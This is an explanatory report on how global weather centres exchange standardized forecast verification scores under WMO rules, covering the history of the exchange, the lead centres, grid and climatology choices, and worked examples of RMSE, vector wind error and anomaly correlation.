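# Standardized international exchange of forecast verification scores

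## What the exchange is and how it began

In the international exchange of forecast verification scores, the world's global weather forecasting centres share monthly results showing how well their forecasts matched the actual weather. Each centre scores its own forecasts, using common rules set by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water. WMO has also appointed lead centres, which collect, check and archive the results and publish charts comparing the centres.

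In this report, verification means measuring how well forecasts matched what happened. A score is a number calculated with a fixed formula from a set of forecasts and the values used to check them. The Manual is WMO-No. 485, which WMO (2023) calls "the single source of technical regulations" for the forecasting systems of the centres it designates. The verification procedures are in its appendices.

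### How a centre makes a global forecast and verifies it

A global forecast starts from observations made by weather stations, ships, buoys, aircraft, satellites and radiosondes, which are balloon-borne instruments that measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise through the atmosphere. No centre could gather all these observations alone. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, runs one of the leading global models. According to ECMWF's *Working with the WMO*, all of its forecasting depends on the exchange of observations through WMO.

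Observations are dense over Europe and sparse over the Southern Ocean, but a model requires a value for every quantity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. The centre therefore takes a short forecast for the present moment from its previous run and corrects it towards the new observations, giving more weight to those it trusts more. The result, called the analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one time. Each centre makes its own analysis and decides how long to wait for late data before closing it. In 2001, ECMWF waited several hours longer than the British and American centres.

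The model starts from the analysis and repeatedly applies physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, advancing a few minutes of simulated time at each step, until it has covered ten days or more. The time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes is the lead time. WMO uses "medium range" for lead times of 72 to 240 hours, and most of the exchange concerns forecasts of 240 hours or less. A single run is called a deterministic forecast. Because small errors in the analysis grow during the run, centres also produce ensembles by repeating the forecast many times with small differences, and they calculate probabilities from the results. If 30 members of a 50-member ensemble predict rain in a town, the raw probability of rain there is 60 per cent.

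CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how closely it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a better decision. The exchanged verification scores measure quality, so a perfect forecast of the wind over an empty stretch of ocean scores as well as a perfect forecast for a harbour.

Nobody measures the atmosphere everywhere, so there is no complete record of what actually happened. A forecast can be compared with the analysis for the day it was predicting, which covers the whole globe but comes partly from the same model as the forecast. It can also be compared with radiosondes, which are more independent but are launched mostly from land.

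The choice between verifying forecasts against analyses and against radiosondes can change the result a good deal. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001) showed this in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, using forecasts of 500 hPa height from the Met Office, the British national service. This is the altitude at which air pressure has fallen to 500 hectopascals (above five kilometres), and it is the traditional field for comparing global models. In the year to August 2001, the Met Office's five-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere had a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference) of 72 metres against its own analyses. Against radiosondes, the same forecasts had an error of 53 metres when they started at midnight Universal Time and 57 metres when they started at noon. The errors against radiosondes were smaller because most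 radiosondes in that hemisphere are launched well away from the belt over the Southern Ocean where the weather varies most. Comparing one centre's error against radiosondes with another's error against analyses would therefore not show which model was better.

Many scores also need a climatology, the long-term average and spread of a quantity for a given place and date. Centres can compute a score using departures from the climatology instead of raw values, so that forecasts get no credit for merely predicting that Paris will be warmer in July than in January. But two centres that use different climatologies can then get different scores for identical forecasts.

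### What the comparison is for

For deterministic forecasts, each centre computes its own scores and sends them to the lead centre, which does not recompute them. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, the purpose is to give operational forecasters consistent information about the products they rely on and to let the centres compare and improve their models. Many of these forecasters work in national services that have no global model of their own.

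An episode from 1999 illustrates what a shared set of scores can reveal. On 26 February, an instrument on the American satellite NOAA-11 failed, and the worldwide supply of satellite soundings (profiles of temperature and moisture) fell by half. A newer satellite, NOAA-15, was already in orbit, but its ready-made soundings were not distributed until 5 May. Until then, only centres that could feed the satellite's raw measurements into their analyses could use it.

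WMO's *Expert Team to Evaluate the Impact of Changes of the GOS on GDPS* (2000) reports that an expert team then compared the exchanged scores of seven centres for three-day forecasts. In the southern hemisphere, where satellite data matter most, errors rose markedly between February and April at five of the seven. They rose only slightly at the American centre and fell at the Met Office, the only two centres using NOAA-15 data by April. In the northern hemisphere, the seven centres' scores moved more or less together.

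A single centre would have had trouble seeing this in its own figures, because a bad month can also come from unusually difficult weather or a change to the model. The team was still cautious about the result, because the loss of data was very large, the centres recovered from it in different ways, and a better instrument and a better method of using it arrived at the same time. The team also noted that the exchanged scores measure only the broad features of the weather in global models, so they might not show a smaller or more local loss of data.

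### From research project to monthly routine

In the 1970s, each comparison of global models was a separate research project. Researchers collected a few winter forecasts from several models, or the output of three models over a limited period, and wrote a paper. Users with particular needs developed their own methods. The United States Navy, which had little experience judging forecasts beyond three days, began a four-part project in 1983 to devise a procedure for judging forecasts of five to ten days.

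WMO's research commission, the Commission for Atmospheric Sciences (CAS), meanwhile sponsored a joint comparison of forecasts made by computer model, a method called numerical weather prediction (NWP). *Results of the WMO/CAS NWP data study and intercomparison project for forecasts* (Bengtsson and Lange, 1981) covered forecasts for the northern hemisphere in 1979–80. A second report under the same project title, by Lange and Hellsten (1983), covered forecasts for 1983. Simmons and Hollingsworth, who date Lange and Hellsten's work to 1984, describe it as the pilot study for the monthly exchange that followed.

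The date when the pilot became routine is less certain. The first standard procedures were those of the Commission for Basic Systems, the WMO body then responsible for operational forecasting, but WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2012) dates them only to "many years ago". The firmest evidence is a chart by Simmons and Hollingsworth of the monthly data that ECMWF, the Met Office and the American national centre had exchanged from January 1989 onwards. The exchange was therefore running by then, and it probably began within five years of the pilot. It may well be older than 1989, because January 1989 could simply be the first month the chart needed. Its curves are twelve-month averages that begin in 1990.

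Seasonal forecasting, which came later, shows what the field was like without an exchange. By 1998 several institutions were putting seasonal forecasts for the same regions on the internet, and the forecasts differed substantially. WMO's *Expert Meeting on Implementation of GDPS Centres Final Report* (1998) records experts' concerns that this confused the public and reflected badly on the science. Such forecasts were assessed locally and piecemeal, and the experts judged that results were routinely shared much less than those for ordinary weather forecasts.

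The experts' remedy followed the approach already taken in weather forecasting. The research commission had tried out some measures at a meeting in Toulouse in November 1997, and the experts now recommended a pilot exchange of a limited number of scores. They wanted enough scores to be meaningful, but few enough that most providers would take part, including research institutes outside the national weather services.

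### New rules and a lead centre

In 2000 the expert team noted that centres still computed the scores in different ways despite the common standard. Richardson and Mittermaier (2011), in *The importance of standardised verification procedures for inter-comparison of global NWP model forecasts*, reported that centres had not always used the latest list of radiosonde stations, had no common climatology and had made some errors.

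In 2008 the chair of a WMO coordination team proposed a group to update the old procedures. The Commission for Basic Systems endorsed it the following year as the Coordination Group on Forecast Verification, chaired by David Richardson of ECMWF. The group rewrote the standard and listed the duties of a lead centre for deterministic forecasts, which did not yet exist. Centres were still emailing one another monthly averages in a fixed text format, according to WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2011).

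In November 2010 the commission endorsed the new rules, which included a common climatology for all centres, and recommended ECMWF as lead centre. The World Meteorological Congress, the meeting of all WMO members, approved both in 2011. ECMWF has since both competed in the comparison and kept its results. Each centre computes its own scores, which makes this dual role less awkward, but the published charts still come from one of the centres being compared.

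Adoption took longer than approval. In May 2012 the coordination group tabulated the progress of fourteen centres. Only ECMWF was routinely producing the new scores in the new file format. Nine others gave a date later that year for doing so, and four gave no date.

The names have changed since then. WMO's *Manual on the Global Data-processing and Forecasting System* (2010) still used the name in its title, usually shortened to GDPFS, for the worldwide network of forecasting centres. The 2023 edition calls the network the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS). The Commission for Basic Systems no longer exists. The Commission for Observation, Infrastructure and Information Systems now recommends changes to the verification rules, and WMO's Congress or Executive Council decides on them. The older names still appear in many places, including ECMWF's guidance for participating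 centres.

### The lead centres and their hosts

The deterministic exchange is the oldest of several branches. The table gives the hosts that WMO lists in the Manual as updated in June 2024.

| Type of forecast | Host of the lead centre | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | ECMWF | Verification |
| Ensemble | Tokyo (Japan Meteorological Agency) | Verification |
| Ocean waves | ECMWF | Verification |
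| Seasonal | Seoul and Washington, jointly | Coordination of multi-model ensembles |
| Tropical cyclones | None listed | Verification |

Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System* directs participants to the climatology that ECMWF supplies for deterministic forecasts. The ensemble centre in Tokyo does not keep a separate one, so the ensemble and deterministic branches use the same reference.

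Centres were routinely comparing wave forecasts as early as 1995, according to WMO's *Wave Forecast Verification*. In 2016 the Commission for Basic Systems recommended ECMWF as lead centre for wave forecast verification. Three years later, most participants in the older comparison were supplying data to the new system, as Haiden, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues reported in *WMO Lead Centre for Wave Forecast Verification established at ECMWF*. Unlike in the deterministic exchange, centres have to send in the forecasts themselves rather than just a file of results, and ECMWF computes all the scores. This prevents differences in how centres compute a score.

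The lead role in verifying seasonal forecasts has moved. In 2011 Australia's national centre and the Canadian Meteorological Centre were jointly the lead centre for verifying long-range forecasts, and WMO's *Forecast Verifications* (2016) still referred readers to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The current version refers them to the website of the lead centre that Seoul and Washington run. That centre's listed job is to coordinate forecasts that combine several centres' seasonal models, and the Manual's list of hosts has no separate entry for seasonal verification.

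WMO has written a standard procedure for verifying tropical cyclone forecasts and described what a lead centre would do, but as of June 2024 it listed no institution in that role.

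## Setting the rules for a fair comparison

Each centre computes its own deterministic scores, so a fair comparison depends on the instructions they all follow. Two centres with the same forecast and reference data should get the same score. The instructions are in Appendix 2.2.33 of the 2023 edition of the Manual, which WMO updated in June 2024. ECMWF still refers participants to Appendix 2.2.34, where an older edition had them, but that appendix now covers ensembles.

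WMO wants the procedures to be as simple as possible to carry out, and it wants every centre to follow them in the same way. These aims can conflict, because a rule that removes a difference between centres usually requires someone to rewrite a program, and a centre that finds the work too great may send nothing. WMO therefore makes one set of scores mandatory and recommends that centres add a second set if they can.

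"Mandatory" is weaker here than in everyday use. WMO explained in the Manual's 2010 edition that members must do their utmost to apply any practice worded with "shall", but can notify the Secretary-General of a specific deviation. They need not give notice if they don't follow a practice worded with "should".

Each centre must tell the lead centre once a year how it has implemented the procedures, and must also report changes to those procedures or to its forecast model. Without these reports, nobody outside the centre could tell whether a sudden improvement in its scores came from a better model or a new scoring program.

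### What the 2009–2012 review found

Most of the current rules go back to the Coordination Group on Forecast Verification, which first met at ECMWF on 24–26 November 2009, according to WMO's *CBS Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV)* (2011). The older standard already specified a 2.5° latitude-longitude grid and an official list of radiosonde stations, updated yearly.

Neither had made the scores consistent. Richardson and Mittermaier reported that centres used different methods to transfer their forecasts to the 2.5° grid. Centres also worked from old station lists and dropped further stations after their own quality checks, so their lists diverged again. In January 2011 the group heard from the German, Canadian, Japanese and British services and from ECMWF. WMO noted that all five were already computing the exchange scores but would have to change something to meet the new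 rules.

Richardson and Mittermaier compared scores for the same forecasts under different procedures to see how such differences affected the results. They calculated errors in ECMWF's forecasts of 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere for June to August 2008, once with the 2008 station list and once with the 2000 list. They did the same for wind over Europe at 850 hPa, about 1.5 kilometres up, and also tried another way of interpolating the forecast to each station. They then scored three models' temperature forecasts from the winter of 2007–08, once with a climatology from the 1980s and once with a newer one.

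The forecasts stayed the same within each test, so any gap between the curves came from the procedure. Richardson and Mittermaier showed the results as graphs without giving numbers, but they singled out the choice of climatology as one that could greatly affect scores.

Three centres then studied the effect of the new rules. ECMWF compared statistics from the old and new procedures and examined the effects of grid resolution, smoothing, climatology and the method of averaging over time. The Canadian Meteorological Centre compared interpolation methods and tested the use of the model grid point nearest to each station. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) tested the change of climatology. WMO's account of the group's May 2012 meeting lists these studies but doesn't give their numerical results, which the group planned to combine in a paper.

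The review is therefore good evidence that centres followed different procedures, but weaker evidence of how much each difference mattered. The error of the Met Office's five-day forecasts from 2001 ranged from 53 to 72 metres depending on the reference, which gives a better idea of how much a score can change when the forecasting system stays the same.

### What every centre has to score

WMO sets most of the variables and regions for which centres report scores, which limits their ability to report only those where they did best. The table shows what the Manual requires for the upper air, at levels given by their pressure. The 850 hPa level is in the lower atmosphere, 500 hPa is in the middle, and 250 hPa is near the jet streams, at about ten kilometres.

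| Variable | Outside the tropics | In the tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure | Mandatory, against analyses only | Not included |
| Height of pressure level | 850, 500 and 250 hPa; 100 hPa recommended | 850 and 250 hPa |
| Temperature | 850, 500 and 250 hPa; 100 hPa recommended | 850 and 250 hPa |
| Wind | 925, 850, 700, 500 and 250 hPa; 100 hPa recommended | 850 and 250 hPa |
| Relative humidity | 850 and 700 hPa, recommended | 850 and 700 hPa, recommended |

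The traditional 500 hPa height is missing from the tropical column. The Manual gives no reason, but pressure patterns are weak near the equator, and height forecasts there reveal less about a model than wind forecasts do.

WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012), the draft that the coordination group reviewed that year, made humidity mandatory both in the tropics and outside them, and required scores for every 12 hours of the forecast. The current Manual no longer makes humidity mandatory. It requires scores only every 24 hours, up to 240 hours or the end of the forecast, and recommends the 12-hour steps. These changes make it easier for centres to take part, but a forecaster who wants to compare all the centres on humidity may find that some have sent no humidity scores.

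Centres have to score the runs that start at 00 and 12 Universal Time separately. A centre that runs its model at other times must label its scores accordingly. The Met Office figures show why the runs need separate scores. Its midnight and noon forecasts did equally well against analyses, but their scores against radiosondes differed by four metres, mainly because different stations had launched balloons at each hour.

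When Simmons and Hollingsworth compared ECMWF with the American centre, the exchanged scores covered different starting times for the two centres. They judged that this ruled out a straightforward comparison against radiosondes in the southern hemisphere. With separate scores for each starting time, a user can compare the midnight runs of both centres.

The Manual also fixes nine areas:

- the northern and southern hemispheres polewards of 20°, and the tropics between them
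- North America, Europe with North Africa, Asia, and Australia with New Zealand
- the two polar regions, from 60° to the pole

The polar regions were added last, at the request of WMO's working group on numerical experimentation and its panel of polar experts. The Met Office and ECMWF tried out the scores, and in May 2012 the coordination group agreed to add both regions.

The areas need exact boundaries as well as names. The Manual's "Europe/North Africa" extends from 25° to 70° north and from 10° west to 28° east, which includes part of the Sahara but not Moscow. For some of their own results in 2001, Simmons and Hollingsworth used a "Europe" from 35° to 75° north and from 12.5° west to 42.5° east, an area that the Sahara lies outside and that extends far enough east to include Moscow. Both choices are reasonable, but scores for the two areas are not comparable.

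The Manual counts grid points on the boundary of an area as inside it. Without this rule, centres could score different areas, because the verification grid has a row of points exactly at 60° latitude, where the polar regions begin, and some centres might include that row while others left it out.

### Putting forecasts on the same grid

Models differ in how finely they divide the atmosphere, so for verification against analyses, every centre transfers its forecast and its analysis to a grid with points every 1.5° of latitude and longitude, or about every 167 kilometres from north to south. This grid has 29,040 points, up from 10,512 in the old 2.5° grid, but it is still much coarser than the grid of a modern global model.

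WMO's choice of a 1.5° grid is a compromise. The grid has to suit models of different resolutions, and a model needs several of its own grid lengths to represent a weather feature properly. The available climatologies have limited resolution too. WMO also wanted to limit the computing required and to follow trends over many years, which requires a grid coarse enough for older forecasts. However, a compact storm 100 kilometres across can fall between grid points, so a centre that improves its forecasts of such storms may see little improvement in these scores.

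The method a centre uses to move its forecast to the grid also matters, so the Manual requires one that retains features at the scale of the grid and adds no smoothing. It gives separate instructions for the two common ways of storing a forecast.

Some models store a field, such as temperature, as a sum of waves of different lengths around the globe, called a spectral field. A grid needs one point for a wave's crest and one for its trough, so it can represent only waves at least two grid intervals long. On a 1.5° grid, the shortest such wave spans 3°, and 120 waves of that length fit around the Earth. The centre therefore keeps the waves up to number 120, a limit known as T120, and discards the shorter ones. The shortest remaining wave is about 333 kilometres long.

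Other models store values at grid points. For these, the centre has to use area weighting, which means averaging the model's values over the area that each verification point represents, with each value weighted by how much of that area it covers. If the model has points every 0.25°, each average uses the 36 model grid boxes that fit into one box of the verification grid.

Under the old rules, two centres could have reported different scores for the same forecast because they had no fixed method for putting it on the verification grid. If one centre took the model value closest to each verification point, it would keep local detail that the coarse grid cannot represent. If the other averaged over a much wider area, it would flatten the forecast's highs and lows, and flatter fields often have smaller average errors even though they are less useful to a forecaster.

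### A common climatology

An anomaly is the difference between a value and its climatology. The anomaly correlation measures how well the pattern of forecast anomalies over an area matches the pattern in the analysis, with 1 for a perfect match. An outdated climatology can make a poor forecast look better.

Suppose a forecast covers four equally weighted places, and the table gives the temperature anomalies in degrees. With an accurate climatology, the forecast and actual anomalies have a correlation of zero. Now suppose the centre uses an old climatology from before places A and D warmed by two degrees.

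| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, accurate climatology | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Actual, accurate climatology | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Forecast, old climatology | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Actual, old climatology | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

With the old climatology, the correlation is 0.5. The forecast is the same, but both it and the analysis now contain the warming at A and D, which counts as successful prediction in the score. If all four places had warmed equally, the correlation would not have changed, because the formula first subtracts the area's average anomaly. Real warming is uneven, so replacing a climatology from the 1980s with a newer one can change the scores.

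All centres must now use the climatology that the lead centre supplies. According to Richardson and Mittermaier, the coordination group recommended one based on ERA-Interim, an ECMWF reanalysis. A reanalysis is a long record of past analyses made with one unchanged system, so changes in a centre's methods do not appear as changes in the climate.

The supplied climatology has separate values for 00 and 12 Universal Time on every day of the year. It is already on the 1.5° grid, so no centre has to interpolate it, which could introduce differences. It also contains the normal spread of each variable, which centres need for ensemble scores.

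### Checking against analyses and radiosondes

For everything except sea-level pressure, the Manual requires scores against both the centre's own analysis and a common set of radiosondes. Keeping both is sensible because they have different weaknesses.

Scores against radiosondes and scores against analyses can even show a model improving at different times. When ECMWF's southern-hemisphere forecasts began to improve rapidly in 1997, Simmons and Hollingsworth saw the improvement start about six months earlier in the radiosonde scores. They linked the earlier start to a change ECMWF made to its analysis system in May, which especially improved tropical forecasts. They suggested that the change may have helped more in the subtropics, where many of the hemisphere's radiosondes are, than over the hemisphere as a whole.

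Radiosondes also have measurement errors. Simmons and Hollingsworth put the typical error in 500 hPa height at about ten metres. In the year to August 2001, ECMWF's one-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere had an average error of only 9.1 metres, measured against its own analyses. At such short lead times, a comparison with radiosondes reflects the instrument's error as well as the forecast's.

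The WMO lead centre for radiosonde monitoring updates the common station list every year. The chosen stations must report regularly, and their data must be of sufficient quality and reach all the centres. The lead centre for deterministic verification then tells participants when a new list is available and the date to start using it. A fixed date makes it harder for centres to keep using old lists, as some did before the review.

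To compare a forecast with a balloon measurement, a centre takes the value from the nearest point on the model's own grid rather than the 1.5° grid. According to WMO, some centres may not yet have been doing this in January 2011. Interpolating between surrounding points would usually smooth the forecast a little, and centres could do it in several ways, whereas the nearest point is easy to identify.

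The rule still affects models differently. If grid points are 25 kilometres apart, the nearest one is at most about 18 kilometres from the station. If they are 100 kilometres apart, it can be 70 kilometres away. This fairly reflects what each model offers at that place, but it means that the radiosonde scores measure models at their own resolution, while the analysis scores measure them at a shared one.

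### Surface weather

Surface weather was a late addition to the standard, and in May 2012 the exchange still contained no surface scores. Centres checked their forecasts of rain, temperature and wind mainly over their own countries or selected regions. For rain, ECMWF had made up for the lack of exchanged scores by collecting other centres' forecasts and computing the scores itself.

The coordination group considered a general standard very difficult to set. Hills and coastlines can make temperature and wind differ greatly over a few kilometres, and the centres had yet to agree on stations, quality control, interpolation or averaging. According to ECMWF, an expert meeting in Geneva did not agree on a draft until October 2014.

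The Manual now requires scores for temperature two metres above the ground, wind speed and direction at ten metres, and 24-hour precipitation. It also recommends scores for cloud cover, humidity, dewpoint and six-hour precipitation. The mandatory scores, except those for 24-hour precipitation, use six-hour steps for the first three days and 12-hour steps after that. WMO recommends three-hour steps for the first three days to capture the daily cycle better.

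As with radiosondes, centres use the nearest point on the model's own grid. But in mountains the model's ground may be far above or below the station, because each grid box has only one height. Centres therefore correct the forecast temperature by 0.0065 K for every metre of difference. If the station is at 300 metres and the model's ground is at 800 metres, they add 3.25 K to the forecast before comparing it with the observation.

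Without this correction, much of a model's temperature error in mountains would come from its simplified landscape. But the correction is crude, because it assumes that air always cools with height at the same rate. On a calm winter night, a valley can be colder than the slopes above it, and the correction then adjusts the temperature in the wrong direction. WMO chose a simple formula that every centre can apply over one that would be more accurate in each valley.

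Centres score wind direction only when the observed wind is at least 3 metres per second, because a very light wind has no steady direction to predict. They also have to treat 0° and 360° as the same direction, so that a forecast of 350° and an observation of 10° differ by 20°, not 340°.

A station counts only if it has at least 90 per cent of its data for the period. A station that reports once a day can therefore miss three observations in a 30-day month. The Manual does not explain the threshold, but gaps can distort a monthly score, especially if a storm that was hard to predict also stopped the station from reporting.

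The surface rules differ most from the radiosonde rules in the choice of stations, because there is no common list. WMO asks each centre to include as many as possible of the surface stations whose reports circulate on WMO's telecommunication network, and to send each station's scores separately. Anyone comparing two centres then has to find the stations both have scored. If one centre has scored 6,000 stations and another 4,500, with 4,000 in common, the fair comparison uses those 4,000.

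This saves WMO from coordinating and updating a worldwide list, and a forecaster in Nairobi can look up how each model performs at the local airport. But it leaves more work to the user, and two users who group the stations differently can reach different conclusions about the same models.

For precipitation, centres count how often forecasts and observations exceed fixed thresholds of 1, 10 and 50 millimetres in a day. Because 50 millimetres is extraordinary in a desert but can be part of an ordinary wet season in a monsoon region, WMO advises users to combine stations with similar climates. Centres must send the counts rather than percentages, so that users can see how many cases a result is based on.

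WMO is making a similar change to its upper-air rules. It already recommends separate scores for each radiosonde station and plans to phase out the exchange of radiosonde scores averaged over areas.

### What the rules leave unequal

Even with a common list of radiosonde stations, centres do not use exactly the same observations. The Manual tells centres to exclude measurements with large errors, and recommends doing this by leaving out the values that the centre's own analysis system has rejected.

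Such a system compares each observation with the centre's latest short forecast and flags the observation if the two are far apart. The instrument is usually at fault, but sometimes the forecast is wrong. The centre may then discard a correct observation at a place where its longer forecasts were probably poor as well. A centre with a better short forecast would keep the same observation. This screening can therefore hide some of the weaker centre's errors.

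Centres also differ in the corrections they apply to observations. For example, sunlight can warm a balloon's thermometer, and some centres adjust the reported temperature for this. Under the Manual's rules, those centres verify against the corrected values, so two centres can check their forecasts against different temperatures from the same balloon.

The coordination group recognised the problem in January 2011 and concluded that there was "no simple solution" that would exclude bad data and also give all centres identical observations. The Canadian and Japanese centres, the Met Office and ECMWF then exchanged lists of the stations they had used over five days, and JMA studied the effect on the scores. In May 2012 the group decided that five days were too few and asked for at least a month in summer and a month in winter, preferably July 2012 and January 2013. The current Manual still leaves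 the screening to each centre.

WMO has not standardized the analyses used to verify forecasts, and each analysis may favour forecasts from the model that helped to make it. The Met Office and JMA both tested how much the scores depended on the choice of analysis, and the group considered the results useful enough to ask for summaries on the lead centre's website. In 2011, Richardson and Mittermaier mentioned the possibility of moving away from each centre's own analysis and testing forecasts against a range of analyses, but WMO has not adopted this. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers* (2025), the programme for a workshop meant to inform the next version of the rules, still listed verification against a centre's own analysis as a research topic.

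### The revision now under way

WMO acknowledged in its *Invitation to the first Meeting of the Task Team on Reviewing NWP Standardized Verification* (2024) that the verification standard "has not been updated for years". By then, WMO had required global centres to supply forecasts at higher resolution and with more variables, so the standard covered a smaller share of what the centres were distributing.

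A small team of verification experts has been working on new rules since 2023. Thomas Haiden of ECMWF chairs it, and its other members in 2024 came from Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. The agenda in WMO's *Task Team on Reviewing NWP Standardized Verification* (2025) covers new texts for deterministic and ensemble forecasts, a new appendix for models that cover only part of the globe, and a plan for lead centres to test the revised procedures. It also includes half an hour on machine-learning models, under "any other business".

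In July 2026 the committee responsible for this part of the Manual met in Bonn to prepare amendments, and its agenda included a report from the team (WMO, 2026). *Notification of the fourth session of the Commission for Observation, Infrastructure and Information Systems*, by WMO's Secretary-General (Saulo, 2026), then listed amendments to the Manual on the provisional agenda for the commission's session of 23–27 November.

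## Computing the scores

Once a centre has put its forecast and analysis on the same grid, it has a pair of values for every point. Each score is a formula that turns thousands of these pairs into one number. The current Manual names the scores but does not give the formulas, which ECMWF lists on the lead centre's website.

For height and temperature, centres must report the mean error and the root-mean-square error (RMSE). They must also report the anomaly correlation, but only when verifying against analyses. Wind has two scores of its own, and sea-level pressure has an extra one for its gradients.

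### Weights and average errors

On a latitude-longitude grid, points get closer together towards the poles. Every row of the 1.5° grid has 240 points, so an unweighted average would give the polar regions far too much influence. Centres therefore weight each point by the cosine of its latitude, which is proportional to the area the point represents. The weight is 1 at the equator, 0.5 at 60° and 0.026 at 88.5°, where all 240 points together count about as much as six points on the equator.

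Radiosondes have equal weights, so regions with many stations have more influence on those scores.

In the formulas below, f is the forecast value, v is the value used to check it, w is the weight, and Σ means the sum over all points in the area.

Mean error = Σw(f − v) / Σw

RMSE = √[Σw(f − v)² / Σw]

The mean error shows whether a model is, for example, generally too warm. A perfect forecast has a mean error of zero, but so does a forecast that is five degrees too warm in one half of the area and five degrees too cold in the other. The RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so they cannot cancel.

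Suppose a centre is verifying its forecast of 500 hPa height over an area with only four grid points. The table gives anomalies in metres. The error in the anomaly equals the error in the height, because the centre subtracts the same climatology from the forecast and the analysis.

| Latitude | Weight | Forecast anomaly | Analysed anomaly | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.866 | +60 | +40 | +20 | 400 |
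| 45° | 0.707 | −40 | −60 | +20 | 400 |
| 60° | 0.500 | +20 | +50 | −30 | 900 |
| 60° | 0.500 | −80 | −50 | −30 | 900 |

The weights add up to 2.573. The weighted errors (+17.3, +14.1, −15 and −15) add up to about 1.5, so the mean error is 1.5 / 2.573, or about 0.6 metres. Without the weights, the mean error would be −5 metres, and the forecast would seem too low instead of very slightly too high. The weighted squared errors add up to 1,529. Dividing by 2.573 gives 594, and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 24.4 metres.

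The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Verification Indices* (2023) gives the squared RMSE as the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. Here the squared mean error contributes only 0.3 of the 594. The rest comes from errors in the pattern, so subtracting a constant from this forecast would improve it very little.

WMO also recommends the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which advises WMO on verification, illustrates the difference with ten daily temperature forecasts that have a mean absolute error of 2.8 °C and an RMSE of 3.2 °C. The worst forecast, which was 6 °C too warm, accounts for 21 per cent of the total absolute error but 36 per cent of the total squared error.

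Squared scores are most useful when large errors are disproportionately serious, according to *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989). For surface temperature, wind speed and wind direction, WMO requires the averages of both absolute and squared errors, as well as the mean error, so users can choose among them.

### Wind errors

Wind has a speed and a direction, and a forecast can get one right and the other wrong. Centres therefore calculate the RMS vector wind error. At each point, they subtract the eastward and northward components of the actual wind from those of the forecast wind. They square both differences, add the squares, average the sums over the area with the usual weights, and take the square root.

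If the forecast is a westerly wind of 10 metres per second and the actual wind is a southerly of the same speed, the speed error is zero. But the forecast has 10 metres per second too much eastward wind and 10 metres per second too little northward wind, so the vector error is √(100 + 100), or 14.1 metres per second.

The vector error cannot show why a forecast was wrong. A model that makes every jet stream too weak can have the same vector error as one that puts the jets slightly in the wrong place. The mean error in wind speed, which is also mandatory, helps distinguish the two.

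### The anomaly correlation

To calculate the anomaly correlation, a centre first subtracts the area's average forecast anomaly from each forecast anomaly, and does the same with the analysed anomalies. If f′ and a′ are the results, the formula is:

Anomaly correlation = Σw f′a′ / √(Σw f′² × Σw a′²)

In the four-point example, the weighted average anomaly is −2.5 metres in the forecast and −3.0 metres in the analysis. Subtracting these averages leaves forecast values of +62.5, −37.5, +22.5 and −77.5, and analysed values of +43.0, −57.0, +53.0 and −47.0. The weighted products of the paired values sum to about 6,256. The weighted squares sum to about 7,634 for the forecast and 6,408 for the analysis, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 6,994. The anomaly correlation is 6,256 / 6,994, or 0.89.

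A forecast gets a high correlation if its highs and lows are in the right places and have the right strengths relative to one another. Their absolute strength makes no difference. Doubling all four forecast anomalies would leave the correlation at 0.89 but raise the RMSE from 24.4 to 68.1 metres.

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that a simpler version of the formula, which doesn't subtract the area averages, is also in common use. For the original four-point forecast, the two versions agree to two decimal places. But if the forecast is 100 metres too high everywhere, the simpler version gives 0.38 instead of 0.89. Centres that had agreed only to exchange "anomaly correlations" could therefore have sent figures that were not comparable.

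WMO recommends that centres also report the RMS size of the forecast and analysed anomalies. In the example, these are 54.5 and 50.0 metres, so the forecast pattern was slightly too strong. The same figures can also be used to detect a forecast that is too smooth.

The type of weather also affects the correlation. ECMWF (2015) explains that when the westerly winds blow steadily and anomalies are small, the correlation can easily be low while the RMSE is also low, and so looks good. During blocking, when a strong, slow-moving high diverts the westerlies, the correlation can be high even though the RMSE is poor.

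In *Numerical prediction of atmospheric blocking*, Bengtsson (1981) studied such a case from January 1979. In one forecast, the correlation for the longest atmospheric waves fell only from 0.95 to 0.80 over eight days. He considered the forecast exceptionally accurate but attributed the very high correlations to the large changes in the weather during the period.

### Why 0.6 counts as useful

A forecast of the large-scale weather is traditionally considered useful as long as its anomaly correlation is at least 0.6. According to Bengtsson, this figure came from researchers at ECMWF, who evaluated a series of ten-day forecasts in 1979 and counted a forecast as useful until its error grew as large as the normal variation of the weather around its climatology. This limit corresponded to an anomaly correlation of about 0.6 and agreed quite well with separate subjective judgements of the forecasts.

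In theory, the correlation at that limit should be lower. If the forecast and analysed anomalies both have an RMS size of A, and there is no mean error, then:

RMSE² = 2A²(1 − r)

where r is the anomaly correlation. Someone who always forecasts the climatology has an RMSE of A. The model's forecast is equally accurate when 2(1 − r) = 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5. At 0.6 the RMSE is 0.89A, about 11 per cent smaller than the error of the climatology. At zero it is 1.41A, so a realistic-looking forecast with no skill is 41 per cent worse than simply stating the long-term average.

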